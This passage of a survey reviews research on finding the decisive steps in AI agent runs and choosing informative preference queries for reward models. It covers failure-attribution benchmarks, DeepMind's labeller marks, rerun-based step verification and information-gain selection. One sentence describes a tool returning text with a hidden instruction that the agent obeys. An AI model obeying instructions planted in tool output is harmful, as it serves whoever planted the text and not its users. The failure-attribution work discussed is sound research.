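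The developers turned each pivotal token into a preference pair, which consisted of the text so far, one next token that raised the success rate and one that lowered it. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more likely without fitting a separate reward model. They used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare when questions are very easy or very hard. Programs judged all the answers by comparing them with the known solution or running tests.

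Training on pairs of pivotal tokens raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3 to 53.6. A second round of training, on whole responses ranked by GPT-4o, raised it to 56.1. With the second round alone, the score was 52.4. The two rounds used different questions and sources of labels, so the results show that training on pivotal tokens helps, but not that a pair of tokens is more useful for training than a pair of whole responses.

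### Asking a model to name the step

Researchers call the second method automated failure attribution. The target is usually the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model identifies that step. When several agents work together, researchers also report agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the model identifies the agent responsible. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

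The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each annotated with the cause of failure. In *DeFA* (2026), a baseline that prompts a model step by step identified the exact decisive step in 22 to 27 per cent of these runs. It came within one step in about 41 per cent and within three steps in about 60 per cent. Deshpande and colleagues measured the 11 per cent figure in 2025 on a different task, finding every error in a run.

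A score of 27 per cent is hard to judge without knowing where the labelled steps tend to fall. If annotators had blamed the last step in 30 per cent of runs, a program that always answered "the last step" would score higher without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes subtracting the best score that can be had by always choosing the first, middle or last step, or by guessing at random. Only the remainder is evidence that the model used the content of the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) looked for other shortcuts in these benchmarks and found that each one it examined had a weakness that let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without checking any step against another.

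The labels are uncertain when people choose them. The students who annotated *LongRCA Bench* often picked different steps, so a model could disagree with one annotator and agree with another. *ReCast* (2026) explains how Who&When Pro avoids this problem. Its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs, and the decisive step in each is the one they changed. Models may find inserted errors easier or harder to spot than errors an agent makes itself.

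People agree much more when they check a step that a model has already flagged. For *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), language models judged each step of customer-service and data-science runs, and three experienced data scientists reviewed every flag. The reviewers could accept a flag, accept its location but not its explanation, or reject it. On the first 15 runs, which all three reviewed, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They accepted the location of about 88 per cent of the best model's flags and the explanation of about 65 per cent.

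That 88 per cent is not comparable with the 27 per cent on Who&When, because the reviewers decided whether a flagged step contained an error, not whether it made the run fail, and they did not search for errors that the judges had missed. The work was still slow, taking about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run, or $37 to $55 per run at $110 an hour. People who start from a model's suggestion may also agree with each other because they defer to it.

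The cause of a failure is not always something the agent did. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that returns text containing a hidden instruction, which the agent obeys. They label the tool's output as the root cause and separately record the steps that carried its effect forward. The agent did not choose the text, so a query about this run should compare ways the agent could respond to it.

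### Tools for marking steps

A labeller can mark only the steps that the software displays. In a run described in *Annotrace*, a coordinating agent sends questions to two workers to find out whether the owner of a radio station is a character actor. One worker reasons that the man is a software engineer but then answers "yes". The final answer is still correct. The log stores several rounds of thinking and searching, including the one with the error, as a single block of text. Annotrace splits such blocks into separate rounds so that a labeller can mark the faulty one.

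The tool reads six log formats and lets annotators write their own questions, such as whether a step was correct and how serious the error was. A language model can answer the same questions first. The tool records whether each answer came from a person or a model, and never overwrites a person's decision with a model's suggestion. On 40 runs, it reproduced all 235 units that an earlier team had separated by hand. In its agreement test, two models answering 22 questions about six runs agreed 91 per cent of the time (kappa of 0.82), but this doesn't show how well people would agree.

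### Labellers who mark progress and mistakes

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) is the largest study of labeller-marked moments. Its agents acted in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of toys and furniture. In each five-minute episode, a person gave an agent instructions or asked it questions, and the agent tried to respond. The agents had first learned by imitating recordings of two people playing the same game.

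The team asked labellers to mark individual moments in one episode at a time. They decided against having labellers compare two episodes because each had its own room, conversation and tasks, which would have made the comparison difficult. The labeller watched the episode from the agent's point of view, using the mouse to move backwards and forwards. A positive mark meant that the agent had completed the instruction or come closer to doing so, and a negative mark meant that it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and knocking over other objects earned a negative one. Labellers marked right and wrong answers to questions in the same way.

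Labellers made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had a single labeller. Some episodes showed two people playing, which supplied long stretches of good behaviour. In others, when the agent failed, a second person took control and corrected its mistake.

The team converted the marks into comparisons between points in time. Their inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model gives a score $U$, called the utility, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. For two moments $t_1$ and $t_2$ in the same episode, with $t_2$ the later one, it predicts

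$$P(t_2 \succ t_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1}))}}$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the images and dialogue up to time $t$. If all the marks between the two moments are positive, training treats the later moment as preferred. If they are all negative, it treats the earlier one as preferred. It ignores pairs with marks of both signs between them. If there are no marks between them, it pushes the two utilities closer together.

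If a labeller marks the agent picking up the duck at 20 seconds as positive and knocking over a lamp at 40 seconds as negative, the 30-second point is preferred to both the 10-second and 50-second points. The model gets no direct comparison between the 10-second and 50-second points. The program can form many preference pairs from these two marks by picking different moments on either side of them.

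The reward for each step is the change in utility, $U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$. If the utility is 0 at 10 seconds, 2 at 30 and 1 at 50, the agent gets a reward of 2 for picking up the duck and −1 for the lamp. An agent that repeatedly picked up and dropped the duck would gain little if each drop lowered the utility as much as the pickup had raised it.

To train the agent, the team recreated the starting layout of recorded episodes and replayed the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. The recorded person could not respond to the agent, so the agent could not learn to ask a useful question and wait for the answer. The agent also continued to learn by imitating human players during reinforcement learning.

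In live sessions, people judged 89 per cent of the new agent's interactions successful. The paper gives this as 92 per cent of the human players' rate in one place and 93 per cent in another. The new agent did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone, and it finished sooner. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, its success rate was about double that of the imitation agent. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six scripted tests did well on those tests but badly with people.

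A second round of labelling helped further. On one task, building towers, the team collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent and trained a better agent. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with the better agent and trained again. The final agent scored higher than people on this task.

The team also tried a reward model that predicted the marks directly instead of comparing moments. Agents trained with it improved on imitation but did significantly worse than those trained with the inter-temporal model. The team did not test these marks against ordinary comparisons of two episodes, so the study does not show which makes better use of labellers' time.

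Marks have a weakness that comparisons of complete runs avoid. Each mark counts equally, whether the agent has finished the job or just walked into the right room, and labellers tend to notice what they can easily judge immediately. If an agent has to empty a shelf before it can put the duck there, labellers may mark the first few removals as mistakes, and the agent may then learn to avoid a step it needs. The team warns of this problem. It also found smaller gains for answering questions than for moving objects.

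### Marking good and bad segments

In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), a robot proposes a path and the labeller divides it into good and bad segments by marking where the behaviour changes from one to the other. Every action receives its segment's label. In the paper's grid-world tests, labelling all eight actions in an eight-step path took about two marks on average. The learning algorithm treats a good action as one of the best available in that state and a bad action as one that was not. It then updates its estimate of which reward functions are plausible.

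Cui and Niekum compared this with randomly chosen paths and with a method that asks an expert to demonstrate the right action in uncertain states. In grids with 48 features, their method clearly beat random paths and slowly caught up with the demonstrations. It did better than both for the same labelling effort, if placing a dividing point takes as much effort as giving a demonstration. That equal effort is an assumption, because the labeller was a program that knew the best policy. In another test they added random errors to some of the labels, but no person marked a segment.

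Cui and Niekum's labels also mean something different from DeepMind's marks. If an agent walks towards the wrong room, they count every action in the segment as bad, because each one takes it further from its goal. A DeepMind labeller might mark only the moment the agent entered the room.

### From a located step to a fork

To turn the decisive step into a comparison, the engineer has to show the labeller what else the agent might have done. The engineer restores the situation just before the step and gets a second action by sampling the agent again or by taking one from a stronger model or another run. The agent then continues from each action, and the labeller compares the two continuations, which share the same history up to that step.

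Sampling the agent again does not always produce a different action. Ko and colleagues found that between 9 and 48 per cent of cliffs, depending on the model, were tokens that the model was almost certain to choose. For those, a useful alternative has to come from a source other than resampling.

One continuation per action is weak evidence about which action was better. Suppose the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time after the better action and 40 per cent after the worse one. If it continues once from each, the outcomes differ 54 per cent of the time, and in 22 per cent of those cases the agent succeeds only after the worse action. A labeller who can see the results will probably prefer the worse action in those cases. Several continuations per action would reduce this error but require more computing and more reading.

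### Forks in runs that already exist

Projects often run an agent several times on the same task and grade the results, which creates forks without extra work. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects such forks to test whether models can recognise the better direction before seeing the outcome. It extracts them in two ways from 2,677 graded coding runs on 517 tasks and 1,132 runs on machine-learning research tasks.

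Parallel forks came from pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. A language model read both attempts and found the point where they diverged after equivalent work. It described each direction in a short neutral sentence, and the recorded results determined which was better. Detour forks came from single runs. The model looked for a direction that the agent tried, abandoned after a visible failure and replaced with one that completed the task. It had to quote word for word the passages where the agent committed to each direction, where the first one failed and where the second succeeded. A program then checked that the quotations appeared in the run in the right order.

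Other models then filtered the 4,657 candidates. They discarded a question if every judge could pick the better direction from the wording alone, or if any judge disagreed with the label after reading the whole record. Of the 502 questions left, 172 came from parallel attempts and 330 from detours.

Fourteen models each saw the task, the history and the two directions, but nothing after the fork. Each model answered every question twice, with the order of the directions swapped, and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. The average score fell from 62.3 per cent when a decisive fact was already visible to 21.0 per cent when an observer would have needed to see substantial later work. More reasoning barely changed the scores of the two models on which Pan and colleagues tested it. A model that reads only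 up to the fork is therefore a poor substitute for running both branches.

The labels come from outcomes, usually one per branch, so some may reflect luck. Two people each reviewed the same 100 questions. They expressed a clear preference in 172 of their 200 judgments and agreed with the label in 170 of those. But they knew how each branch had ended, so they might have credited a good result to a choice that had little to do with it.

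Pan and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.6-27B, to judge forks. A copy of the model was given the better direction and wrote out its reasoning, and the model learned to reproduce that reasoning without being given the answer. Its score on tasks it had not trained on rose from 30.0 to 47.9 per cent. The team then added the trained model's judgments to a coding agent's instructions. The agent's success rate on 41 tasks rose from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent when all the advice was correct. These gains show how much good choices at forks can matter, but the forks came from earlier runs on the same 41 tasks, and nobody would know in advance where the forks are on a new task.

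### Testing a step by changing it

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, combined a model's reading with reruns. Their agent, the 8-billion-parameter CK-Pro-8B, answers questions by searching the web and using other tools. The method works on its failed runs:

1. At every step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
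2. The same model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative above 0.65.
3. The program replaces the original action with each high-scoring alternative and lets the original agent finish the task.
4. If the final answer is now correct, the alternative and the original action become a preference pair.
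5. The agent trains on the pairs with DPO, and the process can repeat with new failures.

The original agent completes the run itself, which keeps the training close to what the agent can do. An expert's first move wouldn't help an agent that couldn't follow it up.

On 103 text-only questions from GAIA, the agent's score rose from 35.9 to 49.5 per cent, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 45.6. On a second set of 100 search tasks, it rose from 23 to 29 per cent. A rival method that trained on steps from successful and failed runs reached 44.6 per cent on GAIA and 24 per cent on the search tasks. The scores are averages over three runs, but the test sets are small, and the gap between the two methods on GAIA is about five questions.

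Checking the outcome mattered more than the model's scores:

| How Li and colleagues chose the pairs | Preference pairs | GAIA score |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores and outcome check | 671 | 49.5% |
| Outcome check only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Model scores only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

The scores mainly reduced the number of alternatives to test. Without the outcome check, the method produced six times as many pairs and a worse agent. Evidently, many changes that the model rated as improvements did not make the run succeed, or the agent failed later for another reason. Building the pairs used about 19 per cent more tokens than scoring every step without reruns, not counting the original runs that both methods need.

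The word "verified" is too strong, however, because the check shows only that an alternative succeeded once, not that the step was decisive. Suppose the agent has a 30 per cent chance of success from some point whatever it does there. If five alternatives score highly and the agent tries each once, at least one will succeed 83 per cent of the time, and a harmless original action will be marked as the rejected one in a pair. Rerunning the original action as well would reveal many of these cases. If a model nominated three steps and the project ran 20 continuations from before and after each, it would need 120 reruns, still far fewer than the 1,000 for an exhaustive search.

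### Human judgements and automatic checks

Most of these methods used no human preferences at all:

| Work | How it found the moment | What supplied the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | Reruns with binary search | Known answers and software tests |
| Ko and colleagues | Reruns from successive tokens | Known answers |
| Interactive Agents Team | Labellers' marks | People |
| Cui and Niekum | Marked segments | A simulated labeller |
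| Pan and colleagues | Models reading graded runs | Recorded outcomes, with people reviewing a sample |
| Li and colleagues | A scoring model, then reruns | The final answer, compared with a known one |

Only the DeepMind study trained a reward model on human judgements, and its labellers found the moments themselves. No study in this group located a step automatically, showed people the two continuations and trained a reward model on their answers. The studies with automatic checks give good evidence that a few well-chosen forks can improve an agent. A confusing fork doesn't make an automatic check's verdict worse, but it might make a person's verdict worse, especially if the two actions look equally reasonable and the difference appears only 20 steps later.

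## Which questions teach the reward model most

A team that has found the decisive moments will usually still have more candidate queries than its labellers can answer. The team can rank these queries by how much each answer would improve the reward model, but this requires knowing why the model can't already predict the answer.

Suppose a robot carries plates to a table, and a labeller has to choose between a fast run and a slow one. If nobody has labelled a pair that differs in speed, the reward model can't predict the choice, although the labeller may know the answer at once. A single label would remove much of this uncertainty. Now suppose the two runs are equally fast and careful. The labeller picks more or less at random, so even a perfect reward model would be right only about half the time, and more labels would not help.

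Statisticians call uncertainty **epistemic** if more data can remove it, and **aleatoric** if it comes from randomness in the answer that would still remain. Only epistemic uncertainty makes a query worth asking. When a single model predicts 50 per cent, the uncertainty could be of either kind, so most selection rules compare the predictions of several models that all fit the existing labels.

### Four ways to score a query

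Suppose a project keeps $M$ reward models that fit the answers so far about equally well. For a candidate query, model $m$ assigns probability $p_m$ to the labeller picking the first segment, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_m$ over the models.

Ensemble disagreement, the measure in the 2017 study, is the variance of the predictions:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

Predictive entropy, $H(\bar p)$, measures how uncertain the answer is overall. It is the earlier formula for the bits in a two-way answer, evaluated at the average prediction $\bar p$, so it is highest when $\bar p$ is 0.5. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for training simulated robots from comparisons, used entropy to find the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to switching from one segment to the other.

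Volume removal starts from the set of all reward functions that might be correct and gives each one a weight. When an answer arrives, each function keeps a share of its weight equal to the probability it gave that answer. If the labeller picks the first segment, the share left over is $\bar p$ on average, and if the labeller picks the second, it is $1-\bar p$. The expected share removed is therefore

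$$V = 1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2$$

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of those weights, once they have been rescaled to add up to 1. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known, which comes from the labeller. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that a label can remove.

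The table applies all four measures to five queries, each with three models.

| Predictions | Disagreement | Predictive entropy | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.027 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.44 bits | 0.16 | 0.11 bits |

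Suppose the labeller picks the first segment in the query on the top row. The three models start with a weight of 1/3 each. Multiplying each weight by the model's prediction and rescaling gives 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The entropy of the weights falls from 1.58 bits to 1.23, the 0.35-bit gain shown in the table. If the labeller picks the second segment, the weights are in the opposite order and the gain is the same.

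For the query in the second row, every weight halves and rescaling returns them all to 1/3, so the answer provides no information. The two queries still have equal entropy, because entropy depends only on the average prediction.

Volume removal also rates them equally, because it counts the weight that disappears before rescaling. Both remove half of it, the most that any two-way question can remove. A question comparing two identical trajectories also reaches this maximum, because every reward function scores them equally and every model predicts 0.5. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that such a question is always among the best by volume removal, although its information gain is zero, the lowest possible. They explain that volume removal still worked in earlier robot studies because the search programs tended to settle on more useful questions before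 finding this useless optimum.

Disagreement avoids this problem, but it doesn't always rank queries in the same order as information gain. In the last row of the table, one model gives an answer a 25 per cent chance, while the other two give it almost none. The variance is half that of the row above, but the information gain is higher, because receiving that answer would almost rule out the other two models.

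### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* uses the plate-carrying robot's speed as an example. If the robot knows only that its owner's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, it could try to halve that range by asking for a comparison of 4.9 and 5.1. This would work if the answer were correct, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds. Information gain is higher for a pair that is further apart, because the labeller's uncertainty about a close pair lowers that pair's score.

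Bıyık and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from another car. Their program learns the weights by repeating four steps:

1. It draws 100 sets of weights from the current probability distribution over them.
2. It uses those samples to compute the information gain of each of 500,000 ready-made pairs of trajectories.
3. It shows the best pair to a person.
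4. It updates the distribution with the answer, using Bayes' rule.

In simulations of four tasks with 100 random reward functions, the program that chose questions by information gain found the correct weights faster than one that used volume removal. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes, especially on early questions. Information gain reduced mistakes only slightly compared with randomly chosen pairs, which are often easy to judge because two random trajectories tend to differ a lot.

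Adding an "about equal" answer further reduced mistakes and sped up learning with both methods. It also makes volume removal less likely to select identical trajectories, because the expected answers are no longer split evenly between the available options.

The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a real Fetch robot reaching past an obstacle. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to help them answer consistently. In each experiment they answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one.

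After each question, participants rated how easy it had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, although this difference was significant only on the two simulated tasks. At the end of those tasks, participants saw the behaviour that each learned reward produced and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain (p < 0.05).

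The study is useful evidence because real people answered the questions and judged the result. But both methods chose their questions actively, so the study doesn't show whether participants would have taught the robot just as well with random pairs. The method also predicts difficulty only from the gap in reward, but two long runs of a coding agent may differ greatly in quality and still be very hard to compare, because the labeller has to find the difference first.

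### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. Each query $Q$ has a cost $c(Q)$, measured in the same units as its information gain, and the program stops when

$$\max_Q \big[\,I(Q) - c(Q)\,\big] < 0$$

Questioning stops when the information gained from even the best available question would be less than the cost assigned to it. The cost can represent the labeller's time, how hard the pair is to interpret, or how many similar questions the labeller has already answered.

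To use the rule, a project has to put a price on information. Suppose it values one bit about the reward at $200. A query that requires $73 of expert reading is then worth asking only if it yields more than 0.37 bits, and even the query on the top row of the table yields less than that. If the labeller can judge a short excerpt for $5.50, the threshold falls to 0.03 bits and the query is well worth asking.

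In the simulations, pairs that differed mainly in one feature had a lower cost. The team set the overall level of the cost with 100 simulated users and tested the stopping rule on 100 others. The rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

The proof that the rule is optimal relies on overlap between answers, because a list of questions then can't be expected to teach more than the sum of what each would teach alone. That argument applies to a list fixed in advance, and a project that can react to each answer may do better by continuing. Suppose two reward functions have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the only available question is one the labeller answers in line with the true reward 90 per cent of the time. The answer is expected to provide 0.115 bits of information. If the effort of asking is valued at 0.12 bits, a project following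 the rule would stop.

But 14 per cent of the time, the answer would point to the less likely reward function, and asking again would then be worth 0.47 bits. Asking once, and a second time only after a surprising answer, gives an average net gain of about 0.04 bits. The rule is therefore a sensible default, though following it can mean stopping a little too early.

### Why batches need different questions

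Choosing one query at a time makes the labeller wait while the program updates the model and searches for the next query. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) measured waits of 36 to 146 seconds per query on four simulated tasks. When the program chose ten queries at once, it took about three seconds per query, partly because it searched a fixed list of pairs instead of constructing new trajectories. Batches also let several labellers work at the same time.

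The ten queries with the highest information gain may be nearly identical, so choosing them as a batch can waste answers. In the example with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the first answer provides 0.35 bits. A second answer to the same question adds only 0.22 bits, even if the labeller's two answers are independent given the reward. If the labeller remembers the first answer and repeats it, the second adds nothing.

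A program could instead search for the ten queries that teach the most together. Choosing ten from 200 candidates gives about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ possible batches, far too many to check. One of the shortcuts in the 2024 paper, successive elimination, works like this:

1. Generate 500,000 pairs of trajectories and compute how the two trajectories in each pair differ on every feature.
2. Compute the information gain of every pair and keep the best 200.
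3. Among the remaining queries, find the two with the most similar feature differences.
4. Discard whichever of the two has the lower information gain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until ten queries remain.
6. Collect all ten answers, update the distribution over the weights and start again from step 2.

Another method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two queries with information gains $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a similarity $S$ between 0 and 1, the score of the pair is

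$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1 - S^2)$$

Two identical queries have $S = 1$, so the score is zero however informative each one is. For larger batches, the program computes a similar score from a determinant and repeatedly adds the query that raises the score most.

Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh compared the methods on five tasks with 100 random reward functions each. Simulated users who never made mistakes answered 60 queries per run, or 90 on the harder task of landing a spacecraft on the Moon. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the Moon landing. Taking the ten most informative queries without regard to similarity came last overall. In a separate test of the first four minutes of computing, the determinantal method also learned faster than random selection.

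### Active and random choice in robot tasks

Random pairs sometimes produced better agents than pairs chosen by disagreement in the 2017 ablation, but active selection did better in the studies of 2021. *PEBBLE* first trains the agent without any reward to visit as many different states as possible, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It then compares random selection with disagreement and entropy. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites *PEBBLE*'s results as evidence that the two uncertainty measures beat random sampling on complex tasks.

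Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for this kind of comparison. It has two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm, and programs supply all the labels. One simulated labeller always picks the segment with the higher true reward. The others each depart from it in one way:

- one picks according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often gets close pairs wrong;
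- one reverses 10 per cent of its answers;
- one skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour;
- one reports a tie when the rewards are close;
- one gives more weight to the end of a clip.

The test ran each selection rule ten times on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged walker. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used disagreement for all its experiments because disagreement reliably produced better policies than the other rules from *B-Pref*.

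Another result from the benchmark suggests that this advantage may not carry over to people. The two learning algorithms did fairly well with labellers that were perfect, skipped pairs or reported ties, but often did badly with labellers that gave wrong answers. On Quadruped, allowing ties or skipped pairs worked better than forcing the perfect labeller to choose. A rule that selects close pairs would probably get more wrong answers from people, unless they can report a tie or skip the pair.

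*SENIOR* is designed to avoid close pairs. Its selection rule draws random pairs of clips, keeps those in which the robot arm moves the most, and then picks the pairs in which the arm's direction differs most between the two clips. A second component rewards the agent for exploring rarely visited states that resemble those in the preferred clips.

Ni and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or closing a window. The budget was 250 labels for four tasks and 1,000 for the other two, with five training runs per task. They added their components to the existing methods PEBBLE, which chooses queries by entropy, and MRN, which chooses them by disagreement.

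| Method | Average success without SENIOR | Average success with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 86% |
| MRN | 54% | 97% |

On the door-locking task, the combination with MRN succeeded almost every time after 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more to do as well.

These are large gains, but selection accounts for only part of them. When the team removed either the selection rule or the exploration rule, the agent still did better than MRN alone but worse than with both. The selection rule helped most with locking the door, and the exploration rule worked well for pressing a handle. The method beat other active rules, but the experiment had no version with randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't show how much any of these rules gained over random choice.

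The result is harder to interpret because the labels came from a program that read off the true reward. The rule is meant to find pairs that people can compare easily, but the program makes no more mistakes on two similar clips than on two different ones. The gain must therefore have come from something else, perhaps from the fact that clips with more movement reveal more about the task. When the team deliberately made 10 per cent of the labels wrong, performance fell sharply on both tasks it tested, which suggests that easier questions could help a great deal with real labellers.

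*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also combines selection with exploration. Its agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and plans with that model. While preference labels are still available, the planner favours actions expected to earn a high reward or to reduce uncertainty about the reward, the surroundings or the value of later states.

*UBP2* chooses queries using both the predicted reward and the uncertainty about it, so an uncertain pair of promising clips ranks above an equally uncertain pair of poor ones. It ranks pairs from all the recorded behaviour instead of a random sample. It measures uncertainty about the reward with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which, like information gain, subtracts the average uncertainty within each model from the uncertainty of all the models combined. This separates epistemic uncertainty from noise.

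Nabail and colleagues report that, on Meta-World with labels computed from the true reward, *UBP2* needed less experience to learn, on average, than earlier methods, including ones that plan without seeking out uncertainty. *UBP2* differs from those methods in its planning, exploration and queries, so the comparison can't show how much the choice of queries contributed.

### Choosing pairs of responses for language models

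A language model can generate many responses to the same prompt, so a selection rule can decide which two to compare. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compares such a rule with choosing two at random.

To measure uncertainty without training several reward models, they trained one and used a Laplace approximation, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their fitted values. A steep rise means the labels determine the weights well, because few other values would fit the labels almost equally well. Doing this for every weight would take too much computation, so they applied it only to the last layer, which has about 512 weights.

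For each prompt, the program draws one plausible reward function at random and takes the response that this function scores highest. It then chooses a second response to compare with the first, guided by a setting called $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, it picks the response that makes the result of the comparison most uncertain. At $\alpha = 1$, it favours other responses that are likely to be good.

The policy and the reward model were both versions of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. PairRM, a separate model trained on a large collection of preferences, took the place of human labellers.

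| Pairs used for training | Accuracy with random pairs | Accuracy with active selection, by $\alpha$ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 57.7% to 59.7% | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 58.7% to 63.5% | 1 |

Accuracy here is how often the reward model predicted PairRM's choice on new prompts, and guessing would score 50 per cent. Cercola and colleagues describe the best results as improvements of 6 and 14 per cent, which are gains of 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points.

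Active selection did better than random selection at every setting in both experiments, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but the size of that advantage is much less certain. The second experiment had only one run per setting, and its model trained on random pairs scored slightly lower than the one in the first experiment, despite having two and a half times as many labels. The best setting also changed from $\alpha = 0.5$ to $\alpha = 1$, and a project wouldn't know in advance which to use.

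The setting with the largest gain mostly paired good responses with other good responses, without selecting for uncertainty. Such pairs may help because the reward model has to distinguish between good responses when it is used to train the policy. The team measured only the reward model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gain would lead to a better language model.

Lightman and colleagues got a larger gain by selecting convincing wrong solutions, but their rule, unlike measures of uncertainty, needed an automatic check of the final answer.

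### Why the gains are often small

Random selection is a strong baseline. Early in training, the reward model has learned so little that almost any pair is informative. A two-way answer carries at most one bit, so if random pairs yield 0.25 bits on average, a perfect selection rule could at most quadruple the information per label. Random pairs are also varied, whereas an active rule that sends queries in batches needs another way to ensure variety.

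Information gain has worked best on problems where the reward has three to six features. A program can represent the uncertainty about so few weights quite accurately with 100 or 1,000 samples. A deep reward model may have millions of weights, and an ensemble of three networks covers only a tiny part of the possibilities. Some of the disagreement between the networks comes from chance differences in training and is a poor guide to how much the model would learn from a label. If the uncertainty estimate is poor, the top-ranked pairs may be little better than random ones.

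Actively chosen pairs can also be harder to judge. If labellers made mistakes on 5 per cent of random pairs but 25 per cent of actively chosen ones, the chosen pairs would have to be almost four times as valuable to make up for the mistakes. Information gain can allow for this if the reward model includes a realistic estimate of how often people make mistakes. Disagreement between predictions doesn't account for it directly.

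Finally, learning more about the reward doesn't always improve the agent. A driving agent gains little from learning whether a crash at 100 kilometres an hour is slightly better than one at 110, since it should avoid both. A comparison may also be of little use if it shows behaviour that the policy no longer produces. *PEBBLE* describes the ideal criterion for choosing queries as the expected value of information, meaning how much the agent would improve after training on the updated reward. Computing this exactly would require predicting everything the updated policy might do, for every possible answer to every candidate query. Researchers therefore use measures of uncertainty instead, but a query can score highly on these without changing what the agent does.

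Even a small gain can be worthwhile if labels are expensive. Reducing the number of judgements by a fifth through better selection would save less than ten dollars on a 2017 Atari run, but $14,600 on 1,000 expert judgements at $73 each. A real project might not save that much, because the experiments that compared selection methods with random choice used programs as labellers, and people may take longer over close calls than easy ones, while programs do not.

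## How much to show around the moment

After choosing a moment, researchers have to decide where the clip around it begins and ends. A short clip is quick to view but can leave out what led to the moment or what resulted from it. A long clip takes more of the labeller's time, and because the labeller's answer covers more steps, it is harder to tell which steps influenced it most.

For the robots of 2017, the best compromise was about a second and a half of video. For an agent that repairs software, it depends on how much the surrounding steps help the labeller. Suppose an expert can judge a step alone, with the steps around it, or with most of the run:

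| What the expert reads | Time | Error rate | Maximum information per answer | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step alone | 3 minutes | 25% | 0.19 bits | 0.06 bits |
| The step and its surroundings | 6 minutes | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Most of the run | 15 minutes | 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.05 bits |

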